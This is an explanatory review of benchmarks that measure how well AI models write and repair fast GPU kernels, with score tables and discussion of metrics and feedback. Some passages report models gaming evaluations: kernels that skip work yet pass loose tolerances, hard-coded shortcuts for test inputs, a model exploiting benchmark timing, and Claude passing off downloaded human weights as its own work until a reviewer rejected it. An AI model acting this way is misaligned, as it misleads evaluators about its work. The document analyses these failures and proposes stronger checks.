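| Model | Score, Level 1 | Score, Level 3 | Correct kernels only, Level 1 | Correct kernels only, Level 3 |
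|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning effort) | 40.9 | 29.8 | 51 | 49 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 40.2 | 28.4 | 47 | 45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1 | 28.4 | 48 | 48 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 35.1 | 23.5 | 50 | 48 |
| Qwen3 Max | 32.1 | 22.5 | 42 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.6 | 22.5 | 48 | 45 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 26.7 | 20.1 | 48 | 47 |

The best models score about 40% even with the most detailed prompts, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that generated kernels leave about 60% of the GPU's resources unused. Part of that 60% comes from wrong kernels. Correct kernels reach about half of the attainable speed, with little variation across models or prompts. Scores drop from Level 1 to Level 3 almost entirely because more kernels are wrong. Advice about threads and memory doesn't seem to make correct kernels faster, since GPT-5.2's correct kernels averaged 50% at Level 2, where the prompt omits that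 advice.

Zhu and colleagues don't give a speed score for their own reference kernels, so it is hard to tell how far 50% is from what an expert would achieve. On some tasks, nobody could score well. The Level 1 prompt for the Haar transform prescribes 8 blocks, but the A40 has 84 processors that can each run blocks, so at least 76 of them sit idle. The task's largest input is only 32 KB, which the A40's memory could deliver in about 47 nanoseconds, much less time than it takes to start a kernel.

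The score also rewards keeping the chip busy, even with unnecessary work. In the sum-of-squares example with a billion numbers, a kernel that reads the list once at full bandwidth takes 5.7 milliseconds and scores 100%. A kernel that needlessly reads the list twice takes 11.5 milliseconds but also scores 100%, because it does half as many operations per byte, which halves the attainable speed it is measured against.

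### Matching PyTorch

KernelBench avoids this problem by comparing running times directly. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, gave models 250 pieces of PyTorch code to replace with faster versions: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete neural networks. Their measure, fast_p, is the share of tasks for which the model's code is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch:

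$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \wedge \{\text{speedup}_i > p\}\right)$$

Suppose a model writes five kernels, of which one is wrong and the others have speedups of 0.3, 0.9, 1.2 and 3. The metric fast_p is the share of kernels that are correct and have a speedup above p, so fast_0, which ignores speed, is 80%, fast_1 is 40% and fast_2 is 20%. The score cannot increase as p rises, so counting speed this way cannot narrow the gap with HumanEval.

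With one attempt per task, DeepSeek-R1 did best, producing faster code than PyTorch on 12 of the single operations, 36 of the sequences and one network, or 19.6% of all tasks. OpenAI's o1 reached 16% and GPT-4o less than 4%. Single operations are hard to speed up because PyTorch already runs kernels that NVIDIA's engineers have tuned. Sequences leave more room for improvement because the model can combine several steps in one kernel and access slow memory less often. The models also found a few shortcuts that PyTorch doesn't use. One kernel multiplied a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off the diagonal, by scaling each row or column instead of loading all the zeros, and ran 13 times as fast as PyTorch.

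The choice of PyTorch mode as the baseline makes a large difference. When Ouyang and colleagues timed the kernels against PyTorch with its compiler on, DeepSeek-R1's kernels were faster on 38% of the single operations, compared with 12% with the compiler off. The compiler adds a small delay to each run, which slows down short operations.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed the GPU's memory sizes, bandwidth and arithmetic rate and explained threads, warps and blocks. It made no significant difference to Llama 3.1 70B or DeepSeek-V3. With this prompt, DeepSeek-R1 tried to use the GPU's special matrix instructions in about half of the matrix multiplication tasks, but most of those kernels did not compile.

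Another prompt, which included three worked kernels that use standard optimisation techniques, lowered fast_1 because the models wrote more ambitious code that broke more often. o1 used tiling, which processes data in small pieces that fit into fast memory, in 77% of the matrix multiplication tasks. This made its kernels faster, though still slower than PyTorch's. These early models were given the right ideas but could not carry them out. Expert guidance did speed up the kernels of the three strongest models that Li and colleagues tested in 2026.

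Results on KernelBench have improved a great deal since then. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, 2026) had GPT-5.6 write Triton kernels for the single-operation tasks and compared their speed with the fastest of three PyTorch timings. It wrote correct kernels for 51 of 56 tasks (91.1%). Only 22 of the 56 (39.3%) were also faster than PyTorch after a separate check, with a median speedup of 1.235. The open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote ten correct kernels, one of which was faster than PyTorch.

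GPT-5.6's 91.1% is within five points of GPT-5's 95.7% on HumanEval, but counting speed widens the gap to 56 points. This doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 is that much worse at GPU code than at Python, because the speed test requires code to run faster than professionally tuned library code, and HumanEval has no such requirement. If it did, a programmer asked to write a sorting function would have to beat Python's built-in one, and would nearly always fail.

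Agents with time to experiment have gone much further. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports on KernelBench-Mega, an offshoot for "megakernels", which do the work of many kernels at once. Anthropic's Claude Fable wrote one in CUDA that ran 18.71 times as fast as an optimised PyTorch baseline, compared with 4.34 times for GPT-5.5's entry in Triton. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

### Fast kernels that are wrong

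A high speedup can also mean that a kernel skipped some of the work. KernelBench accepts an output if every number is close enough to PyTorch's, which means within about 0.01 for the 16-bit format that Agarwal and colleagues used. On four of the 60 tasks they tried, the correct answers are so small that an output of all zeros passes. They left these four out of their results.

One of the four applies softmax to each row of a table, so every row of the output should add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 numbers, so a typical correct output is about 0.0000025. One generated kernel split each row into pieces of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each piece. Its rows added up to 384 instead of 1, but the individual outputs were only about 0.001, so the kernel passed with a speedup of 1.74. Agarwal and colleagues thought it was their best result for two days.

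Another kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a 283x speedup. Agarwal and colleagues investigated only because such a speedup is impossible on a task limited by memory bandwidth. By the roofline model, a correct kernel could be that much faster only if PyTorch used less than 0.4% of the available bandwidth. They propose measuring errors relative to the size of the right answer, checking how much of the output a kernel has written, and testing known properties, such as rows that add up to 1. Any one of these checks would have caught both kernels.

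Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that leading models often exploit the tests, for example by hard-coding shortcuts for particular input values. They also consider the PyTorch baseline unrealistically slow unless PyTorch is set to use a GPU's matrix units through a reduced-precision format called TF32. Speed can also require more memory. In their tests, 28% of the best model's kernels raised peak memory use.

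### Against expert code

Expert kernels are a harder test than PyTorch. In *FlashInfer-Bench*, Xing, Zhai and colleagues (2026) collected 1,600 inputs from real language-model serving and asked agents to write the kernels that process them. The agents used four 2025 models: GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Where possible, the researchers compared the agents' kernels with FlashInfer's own.

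The agents came close to human code, or beat it, on RMSNorm, a step that rescales a list of numbers by their typical size. Memory bandwidth limits this operation, so a fairly simple kernel can reach the hardware's maximum speed and an expert has little to improve. Arithmetic speed limits matrix multiplication and attention, so a fast kernel for these has to load the next data while it computes on the current data, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. On more than half of the inputs, the agents' attention kernels ran at less than half the speed of the best human code, and so did their Triton kernels for matrix multiplication.

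The agents' CUDA kernels for matrix multiplication look much better, but some of the agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had called cuBLAS, NVIDIA's ready-made matrix library. That is the right choice for someone who needs a fast program, but it is little evidence that the model can write such a kernel itself. Xing and colleagues recommend blocking library calls during training and allowing them when the model is in use.

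When GPT-5 wrote a matrix multiplication itself, its Triton version took 0.11 milliseconds and its CUDA version took 0.5 milliseconds. Triton's compiler chose the newest matrix instructions automatically, while GPT-5's CUDA code used older ones. For attention, Xing and colleagues told GPT-5 which optimisations to use and how to call the relevant CUDA instructions, but in ten attempts it did not write a correct kernel that used them.

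The pattern held a few months later in *AdaExplore*, whose best RMSNorm kernel was 1.75 times as fast as FlashInfer's, while its best matrix multiplication reached 42% of cuBLAS's speed. *CUDAHercules* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then compared code by models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with the best expert systems, from single kernels to full applications, on three generations of GPU. The models' code often compiled and passed its tests but rarely used the optimisation strategies needed to match the experts. Success was lower still on full applications, because the code also had to satisfy checks specific to each field.

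That was in May 2026, and the strongest models have since caught up on some tasks, as GPT-6 Astra did on the 26 Triton tasks that Li and colleagues set in October. Models still differ more on GPU optimisation than on other work. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an August evaluation of agents on AI research tasks, the best and worst models were 0.40 apart on the CUDA tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 over all tasks.

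### Where models have beaten the experts

CUDA-L2 is the most striking case because matrix multiplication is one of the most heavily tuned operations in computing. *CUDA-L2* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) continued CUDA-L1's training method, with speed as the main reward, and produced a separate kernel for each of 1,000 combinations of matrix sizes. On an A100 GPU, these kernels were on average 19.2% faster than cuBLAS. They were also 11.4% faster on average than a much stronger baseline, which tries up to 100 of NVIDIA's own algorithms for each size and keeps the fastest. The kernels were faster than this baseline on 793 of the 1,000 sizes.

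The model gained on the experts partly through discoveries such as an unusual block height for a matrix kernel. A matrix kernel splits its output among blocks of threads, and programmers normally choose a block height that divides the matrix evenly, such as 128 or 256 for a matrix with 8,192 rows. The model chose 160 and added 128 rows of zeros to make the blocks fit. The padding adds 1.6% more rows, but the kernel was 15.2% faster than the best of NVIDIA's algorithms. With a height of 128 it would have been 0.4% faster, and with 256 it would have been 15.7% slower.

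A team with some of the same members had to cut the headline speedup of CUDA-L1 sharply after its model exploited the timing, so caution is reasonable here. The correctness test is stricter this time. It fills the matrices with zeros and ones, so every result is a whole number, and requires exact answers up to the size that 16-bit numbers can represent. Even so, the result comes from a specially trained model that searched sizes one by one, and a general model asked once for a matrix kernel would do far worse.

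A general model has beaten a human design in a task that scored compression and quality rather than speed. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Infrathon*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a day to compress the stored intermediate results that a video-generating model reuses from frame to frame. The human design shrinks them by a factor of 6.82 on average, and Claude's by 19.86, with better video quality. An automated reviewer rejected an early submission in which Claude had downloaded the human design's weights and presented them as its own work.

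### How much of the running time a faster kernel can reach

A faster kernel helps a whole program only as much as the program depends on it. If an operation takes a share s of the running time and a new kernel makes it σ times as fast, the program saves

$$s\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

of its time. With GPT-5.6's median speedup of 1.235, the saving is 0.6% for an operation that takes 3% of the time and 7.6% for one that takes 40%.

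Agarwal and colleagues measured these shares in real programs on A100 GPUs. They counted matrix multiplication, attention and convolution as optimal when the program used the standard tuned libraries. They counted most of the remaining arithmetic as work that generated kernels could handle.

| Program (producing answers, not training) | Already optimal (% of time) | Within reach (% of time) |
|---|---|---|
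| Language model, 70 billion parameters | 85.9 | 8.9 |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| ResNet-50 (recognises images) | 36.8 | 46.1 |
| DLRM (recommends products or content) | 37.4 | 58.2 |

For the recommender, they wrote 12 new tasks in KernelBench's format. The generated kernels won on five of them, with a median speedup of 1.552, which would save about 8.6% of the program's time. Their table also lists savings of 1.3% and 2.5% for the two language models, but those figures use the recommender's results. GPT-5.6's results on KernelBench would give about 0.7% and 1.3%.

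CUDA-L2 casts doubt on the label "already optimal". Four cuBLAS kernels take up 82.8% of the larger language model's running time on the type of GPU that Su and colleagues used. If kernels like theirs were also 19.2% faster than cuBLAS in this program, its running time would fall by about 13%. The actual saving could be quite different because the number format and matrix sizes would differ, but speeding up the most heavily tuned operations may save more time than speeding up the neglected ones.

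In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared kernels written by five coding agents with the expert kernels that production software uses. When the researchers timed kernels separately, those from four of the agents were on average between 1.6 and 6.6 times as fast as the expert kernels. When they put the generated kernels into 11 complete models, no agent's average speedup was above 1.25 times, and language models ran within 6% of their original speed.

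Of 110 attempts to install an agent's winning kernels in a model, only 22 ran correctly without changes. Most of the failures with a known cause came from conflicts with PyTorch's compiler or from input shapes that the separate tests did not include. Claude Code matched or beat another agent, KDA, on individual kernels, although KDA runs the same Claude model inside a system for planning and review. But after Oliaro and colleagues removed the faulty kernels, KDA's remaining kernels worked in all 11 models, while Claude Code's worked in 6.

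## What changes when the model can compile, run and revise its code?

Most of the scores so far come from single attempts, in which a model writes a kernel without compiling or running it. A misspelled function name lowers the score as much as a wrong algorithm. A coding agent can compile the kernel, read the error messages, run tests and try again, as human programmers do. Ouyang and colleagues found in 2025 that feedback from running the code improved results on KernelBench, and the gains are much larger with newer models.

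### Kernels on their own

*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with and without feedback. The models had to write Triton versions of 210 operations: 110 from PyTorch, 50 from vLLM (a program for serving language models) and 50 from NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. Each kernel had to pass every test over a range of shapes, number formats and memory layouts. The agents in this table used Claude Code, and all figures are percentages of operations solved on an A100 GPU.

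| Model | One attempt | Best of five attempts, no feedback | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41 | 57 | 87 |
| GLM-5.0 | 21 | 36 | 67 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7 | 11 | 62 |
| MiniMax M-2.5 | 2 | 16 | 49 |

Every agent scored at least 30 points higher than five attempts without feedback. Agents can make more than five tries in the 30 minutes they get per operation, but extra tries without feedback helped so little that most of the gain must come from seeing what went wrong. Qwen3.5-27B could evidently write many of these kernels but almost never did so on the first try.

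As an agent, Opus 4.6 solved a larger share of these operations than of SWE-bench Verified, where the AI tools website AI Productivity reports a score of 80.8%. The three strongest models that Li and colleagues tested as agents solved all 26 of their Triton tasks. So for self-contained kernels on NVIDIA chips, little of the correctness gap remains once a strong model can test its work. Comparing with HumanEval would exaggerate this change, because GPT-5 already scores 95.7% there in one attempt. Feedback can add at most 4.3 points to that score, so the gap would shrink even if feedback helped all kinds of programming equally.

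Some weaknesses remain. Opus 4.6 solved 94% of the cuBLAS operations but only 68% of those from vLLM, whose prompts show how to call an operation but not its code. The model may have failed some of these because it guessed wrong about what the operation does, as on CUDABench's shortest prompts. Unfamiliar chips are also a problem. AutoKernel, an agent system built for writing kernels, solved 87% of the PyTorch operations on NVIDIA's hardware but 25% on Iluvatar CoreX, a Chinese chip.

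### Changes to real GPU software

A kernel usually belongs to a larger program, so changing it can also mean changing the C++ code that launches it, the Python code that calls it and the files that control compilation. *SWE-GPU-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) contains 417 tasks based on changes that developers made to 30 GPU repositories, including FlashInfer, Triton and TensorFlow. One task comes from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library of matrix kernels. CUTLASS could add a list of numbers to a matrix product, with one number per row, and the task is to let programmers choose one number per column instead. The developer's version added 71 lines and removed 9, across four files.

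Chen and colleagues scored each answer with the developer's tests, which the models never saw. The tests fail on the old code and pass on the developer's version. In the one-pass setting, a model gets the task description and the full text of the files that the developer changed, and writes its edits without running anything. In the agent setting, it gets the description and the whole repository. It has to find the files to change itself, but it can compile and run code.

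| Model | One pass, compiled (%) | One pass, solved (%) | Agent, solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 100.0 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100.0 | 47.6 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100.0 | 38.5 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100.0 | 24.3 | 55.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100.0 | 21.4 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.3 | 26.0 | not tested |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 31.6 | 12.9 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.8 | 8.1 | 26.5 |

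In one pass, the compile rate rose from 48.3% for GPT-5.2 to 100% for GPT-6-Astra, and the share of tasks solved nearly doubled. Among the answers that compiled, 54% of GPT-5.2's and 49% of Astra's were correct, so the improvement came from compiling more often. Some of that improvement came from following the required format. A fifth of GPT-5.2's answers failed before the compiler ran, because a model in this setting has to copy exactly the lines it is replacing.

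The comparison between older and newer models is also rougher than it looks in the table. Chen and colleagues removed invalid tasks and revised the test scripts before they ran the five newest models. They could no longer run many of the older models, so those models' scores cover only the old tasks they kept. In one pass, code from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in the older group, compiled 68.9% of the time, while code from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in the newer group, always compiled. The revision may account for some of that difference.

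The effect of feedback is clearest for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. All of its one-pass answers compiled, so its 31-point gain as an agent came from correcting code that compiled but did the wrong thing. Feedback reduced how far it trailed GPT-6-Astra from 25 points to 3.

However, the two settings may not cover the same tasks. The five newest models' agent scores all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 300, while most of their one-pass scores correspond to whole numbers out of the 378 tasks that measure only correctness. If the agents ran on 300 of the 378, the omitted tasks could have been harder or easier than the rest. Even if all 92 tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved in one pass were among the 300, its one-pass score on the 300 would be 31%, and feedback would still have added 24 points. Astra's 9-point gain is less certain, because the same assumption would put its one-pass score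 at 62%, above its agent score.

The five newest models used an average of 3 million tokens and 16.5 minutes per task when they worked as agents with feedback, compared with 47,000 tokens and about one minute in a single pass.

### Bigger changes and faster code

Chen and colleagues break the results down by the size of the developer's change, but only for four older models. These are the percentages solved:

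| Model | 1–2 files, one pass | 5 or more files, one pass | 1–2 files, agent | 5 or more files, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 24.6 | 4.8 | 37.5 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17.7 | 4.0 | 29.3 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.7 | 3.4 | 27.8 | 17.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.2 | 9.9 | 31.6 | 17.1 |

Feedback added 8 to 13 points on the small changes and 7 to 17 on the large ones, so the gap between them stayed about the same. Proportionally, the large changes gained far more, probably because a model that edits five files without compiling them easily leaves two of them inconsistent with each other.

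Success rates also tend to fall as a change involves more programming languages. As an agent, GPT-5.1-Codex solved 42.0% of the changes in one language, 25.0% of those in two, 18.2% in three and 12.5% in four or more. The trend is less clear for the other models. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 28.6% of the tasks with four or more languages, almost the same share as with one, probably because that group is very small. Changes in more languages also tend to involve more files, so the two breakdowns partly measure the same thing. Neither effect is specific to GPUs, since changing five files is harder than changing one in any project.

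Another 39 tasks test speed, and Chen and colleagues again report only older agents on them. The agents first had to pass the correctness tests, and few did:

| Agent | Compiled | Correct | Average gain in speed on correct tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 15 of 39 | 3 | 3.3% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 10 of 39 | 2 | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8 of 39 | 2 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 of 39 | 1 | 4.3% |

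With eight successes between four agents, the last column can't rank them. On the three tasks that GPT-5.1-Codex solved, the developers' versions gained 6.4% on average, about twice as much. Most of that difference comes from a FlashInfer task about adding entries to the cache in which a language model keeps earlier results. The developer's version worked out where each entry goes before the timed part began, and gained 11.4%. GPT-5.1-Codex's version repeated that work on every call and copied a number from the GPU back to the ordinary processor, which forces the processor to wait. It gained 2.1%. (Part of the difference is bookkeeping, because work done before the timer starts doesn't count.)

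### The same models on general software

If agents solve at most 58% of these tasks, the natural question is how they do on repositories that have nothing to do with GPUs. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified leaderboard* has results for three of the same models:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-GPU-Bench, agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.8 | 26.3 |

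The gaps run from 40 to 63 points, larger than the gap between HumanEval and CUDABench. Leaked problems probably inflate the SWE-bench Verified scores, but they can't fully explain the gaps. On SWE-rebench, another test of fixing real software, AI Productivity reports a score of 60.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 26.5% as an agent on SWE-GPU-Bench.

The remaining gap can't be attributed entirely to GPU programming. The average SWE-GPU-Bench change covers 3.7 files and 179 lines, and the tasks in the two general benchmarks were not chosen to match that size. A language model wrote SWE-GPU-Bench's task descriptions under instructions to leave out file and function names unless the tests need them. People reviewed every description, but nobody measured how many tasks a human programmer could solve from the descriptions. Some tasks contain no GPU kernel, such as a TensorFlow task about how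 CPU threads share a pool of objects.

Chen and colleagues could separate these causes by building tasks from the Python-only changes they left out. The same repositories contain plenty of these changes. Tasks built in the same way and matched for size would show how well the same agents do in the same projects without GPU code.

Rankings carry over only partly. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Astra 2 points above GPT-5.6 Sol on a general index for coding agents, and the difference on SWE-GPU-Bench is 1.6 points. But DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol are level on SWE-bench Verified and 13 points apart on SWE-GPU-Bench, a gap too large to be chance with about 300 tasks. The agent software could explain some of the gap, since Chen and colleagues ran the GPT models in OpenAI's Codex and the others in OpenCode. In KernelGenBench, moving a model from Claude Code to OpenCode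 changed its score by between 3 and 9 points. The rest of the gap is probably real, and SWE-bench Verified could not have shown it because both models score 96% there.

### Revisions that work but run slowly

Feedback has improved speed less than correctness. In KernelGenBench, Opus 4.6's correct kernels averaged 0.70 times the speed of the reference code when the model had one attempt and 0.78 times when it worked as an agent. On the cuBLAS operations, they ran at about half the speed of NVIDIA's code in both settings. The one-attempt and agent averages cover different sets of solved operations, so the rise from 0.70 to 0.78 may not be a gain.

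Wang and colleagues tracked the agent system GEAK's results round by round in KernelBenchX. Over three rounds, including the first attempt, the compile rate rose from 52.3% to 68.8% and the share of correct kernels from 18.2% to 30.7%. The average speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.58× to 1.44×. They describe this as a decline in performance, but the lower average doesn't show that revision slowed down working kernels.

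The average covers only correct kernels, whose number rose from 32 to 54. If the original 32 kept their average of 1.58, the 22 new ones would need to average 1.24 to bring the overall average down to 1.44. Wang and colleagues report averages consistent with this, 1.16 for kernels that became correct in the first revision and 1.32 for those in the second. The kernels added by revision were slower than the original ones, which stayed about as fast as before.

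Wang and colleagues sorted 352 revisions by type and found that few were meant to make the programs faster. In 102 of them nothing substantial changed, and another 101 corrected masks, the settings that tell a Triton program which positions in a block hold real data.

One of the slow kernels comes from a task called expand_where. The kernel takes each output value from one of two arrays, depending on a third array of true and false values. The arrays can have different shapes, so the kernel has to stretch the smaller ones to fit. GEAK's first kernel did not compile. Its second compiled but matched up the wrong elements when the shapes differed. The third was correct but ran at 0.076 times PyTorch's speed, or about 13 times slower.

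The slowness comes from how the third kernel finds its elements. Say the output has 3 rows of 4 numbers, and one input is a single row that is reused for all three. Dividing output position 7 by 4 gives 1 with a remainder of 3, so the position is in row 1, column 3, and the kernel needs element 3 of the short input. GEAK's kernel repeats this division for every output position and every dimension, and looks up the shape of each array in memory each time. A faster kernel could handle a stretch of one row at a time and work out the row only once. Nothing in the test results pointed to that design, because a slow running time, unlike an error message, doesn't identify a specific problem or show which other design would be better.

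### Repairs in CUDABeaver

Li, Fazzini and colleagues (2026), in *CUDABeaver*, argue that models often repair CUDA code by giving up on its optimisations. In each task, a model starts from a broken kernel and its error messages and has up to five tries. The usual rule is that a repair must be correct and run at 0.7 times the speed of a reference or better. The researchers then varied the speed requirement. These are the percentages repaired by four of the seven models:

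| Model | No speed requirement | At least 0.1 times | At least 0.7 times | At least 1.0 times | At least 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5 | 37.5 | 30.0 | 24.5 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 33.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 15.0 | 7.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 5.0 |

GPT-5.4's 40-point drop is the largest, but it overstates the problem, because a repair that has to be 1.5 times as fast as the reference is an optimisation task. GPT-5.4 still loses 31 points, more than half of its successes, when repairs only have to match the reference speed. Its drop in the second column is stranger. If the timings are right, almost a third of its working repairs ran at less than a tenth of the reference speed, while none of the other six models lost more than 2 points at that threshold.

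The evidence that models replace fast code with slow code is more indirect. About a third of the repairs that succeeded after the first try were slower than the reference, and Li, Fazzini and colleagues compare these with the same model's first-try successes. But the loop stops once a kernel passes, so the later successes come from different tasks, presumably harder ones. A slow repair may mean that the model abandoned a fast design, or that it never had one for that task. To tell which, the researchers would need to check whether the slow repairs dropped techniques used in the broken kernels.

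CUDABeaver also shows that feedback doesn't always help. With the same budget of five tries, four of the seven models did better when they saw their earlier errors, but GPT-5.4 did worse (29.1%, compared with 34.7% for five fresh attempts). The form of the feedback seems to have been the problem. The test program sorted errors into categories and reworded them, and when GPT-5.4 got the raw error output instead, its repair rate rose to 43.7%. GPT-5.4 also produced the same error three times in a row in 72% of the tasks it never solved, and Qwen3.6-27B resubmitted identical code in half of its failures. An agent with a full set of tools can write a small test to find out why its code fails, which may partly explain why agents gained so much more in KernelGenBench.

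### Kernels that span several GPUs

Large models run on many GPUs at once, and moving data between the GPUs can take longer than the arithmetic. Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (June 2026) has 87 multi-GPU problems taken from real software. Each comes with a working PyTorch program that uses NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanging data between GPUs. The model being tested has to replace this program with a CUDA kernel that reads and writes the other GPUs' memory directly.

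Programs that use several GPUs must also coordinate them. Suppose four GPUs each hold a quarter of a list and all of them need the total. Each adds up its own quarter and then reads the partial sums of the other three. If GPU 0 reads before GPU 3 has finished, its total is wrong. If every GPU waits for another's signal before sending its own, the program hangs.

| Model | Solved, one attempt (of 87) | Also faster than PyTorch and NCCL | Solved, three attempts (of 87) |
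|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 22 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 12 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 12 | 31 |
| GLM-5.1 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 0 | 3 |

According to Together AI's announcement, under a quarter of correct kernels beat the PyTorch version, but its own table lists 22 out of 28 for GPT-5.5. The research paper, also called *ParallelKernelBench*, correctly gives the figure as 25% of all problems.

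Weaker models' kernels mostly failed to compile. Stronger models more often wrote kernels that compiled but gave wrong results or hung. The three best models each solved 7 of the 12 problems that require splitting a long text across GPUs, a pattern common in public code. None solved more than 3 of the 17 that require splitting a model's matrices across GPUs.

Gemini 3 Pro also worked as an agent, with access to a terminal, the tests and the speed measurements. It solved 35 problems, 11 more than in one attempt but only 5 more than in three separate attempts. The feedback helped it fix syntax errors, wrong array shapes and simple crashes, but it stopped improving after about 20 steps. The gain was much smaller than the gain from the same kind of feedback on single-GPU kernels. An error in one GPU's code can show up as a wrong number on another GPU or as a program that never finishes, and neither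 result gives much indication of where the error is.

Some of the successes were still useful. One kernel multiplied matrices and collected the pieces from all the GPUs in 87.9 microseconds, compared with 320.6 for the PyTorch version, though the hardware's theoretical limit was about 5. No fast public version existed for one step in NVIDIA's software for training language models, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote a kernel for it that was up to 2.06 times as fast as the original. GPT-5.5 is the strongest model in these results, and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra would probably solve more. Oliaro and colleagues note that the benchmark scores each program in isolation, so these speedups may shrink inside a complete model, as they did in their own tests.
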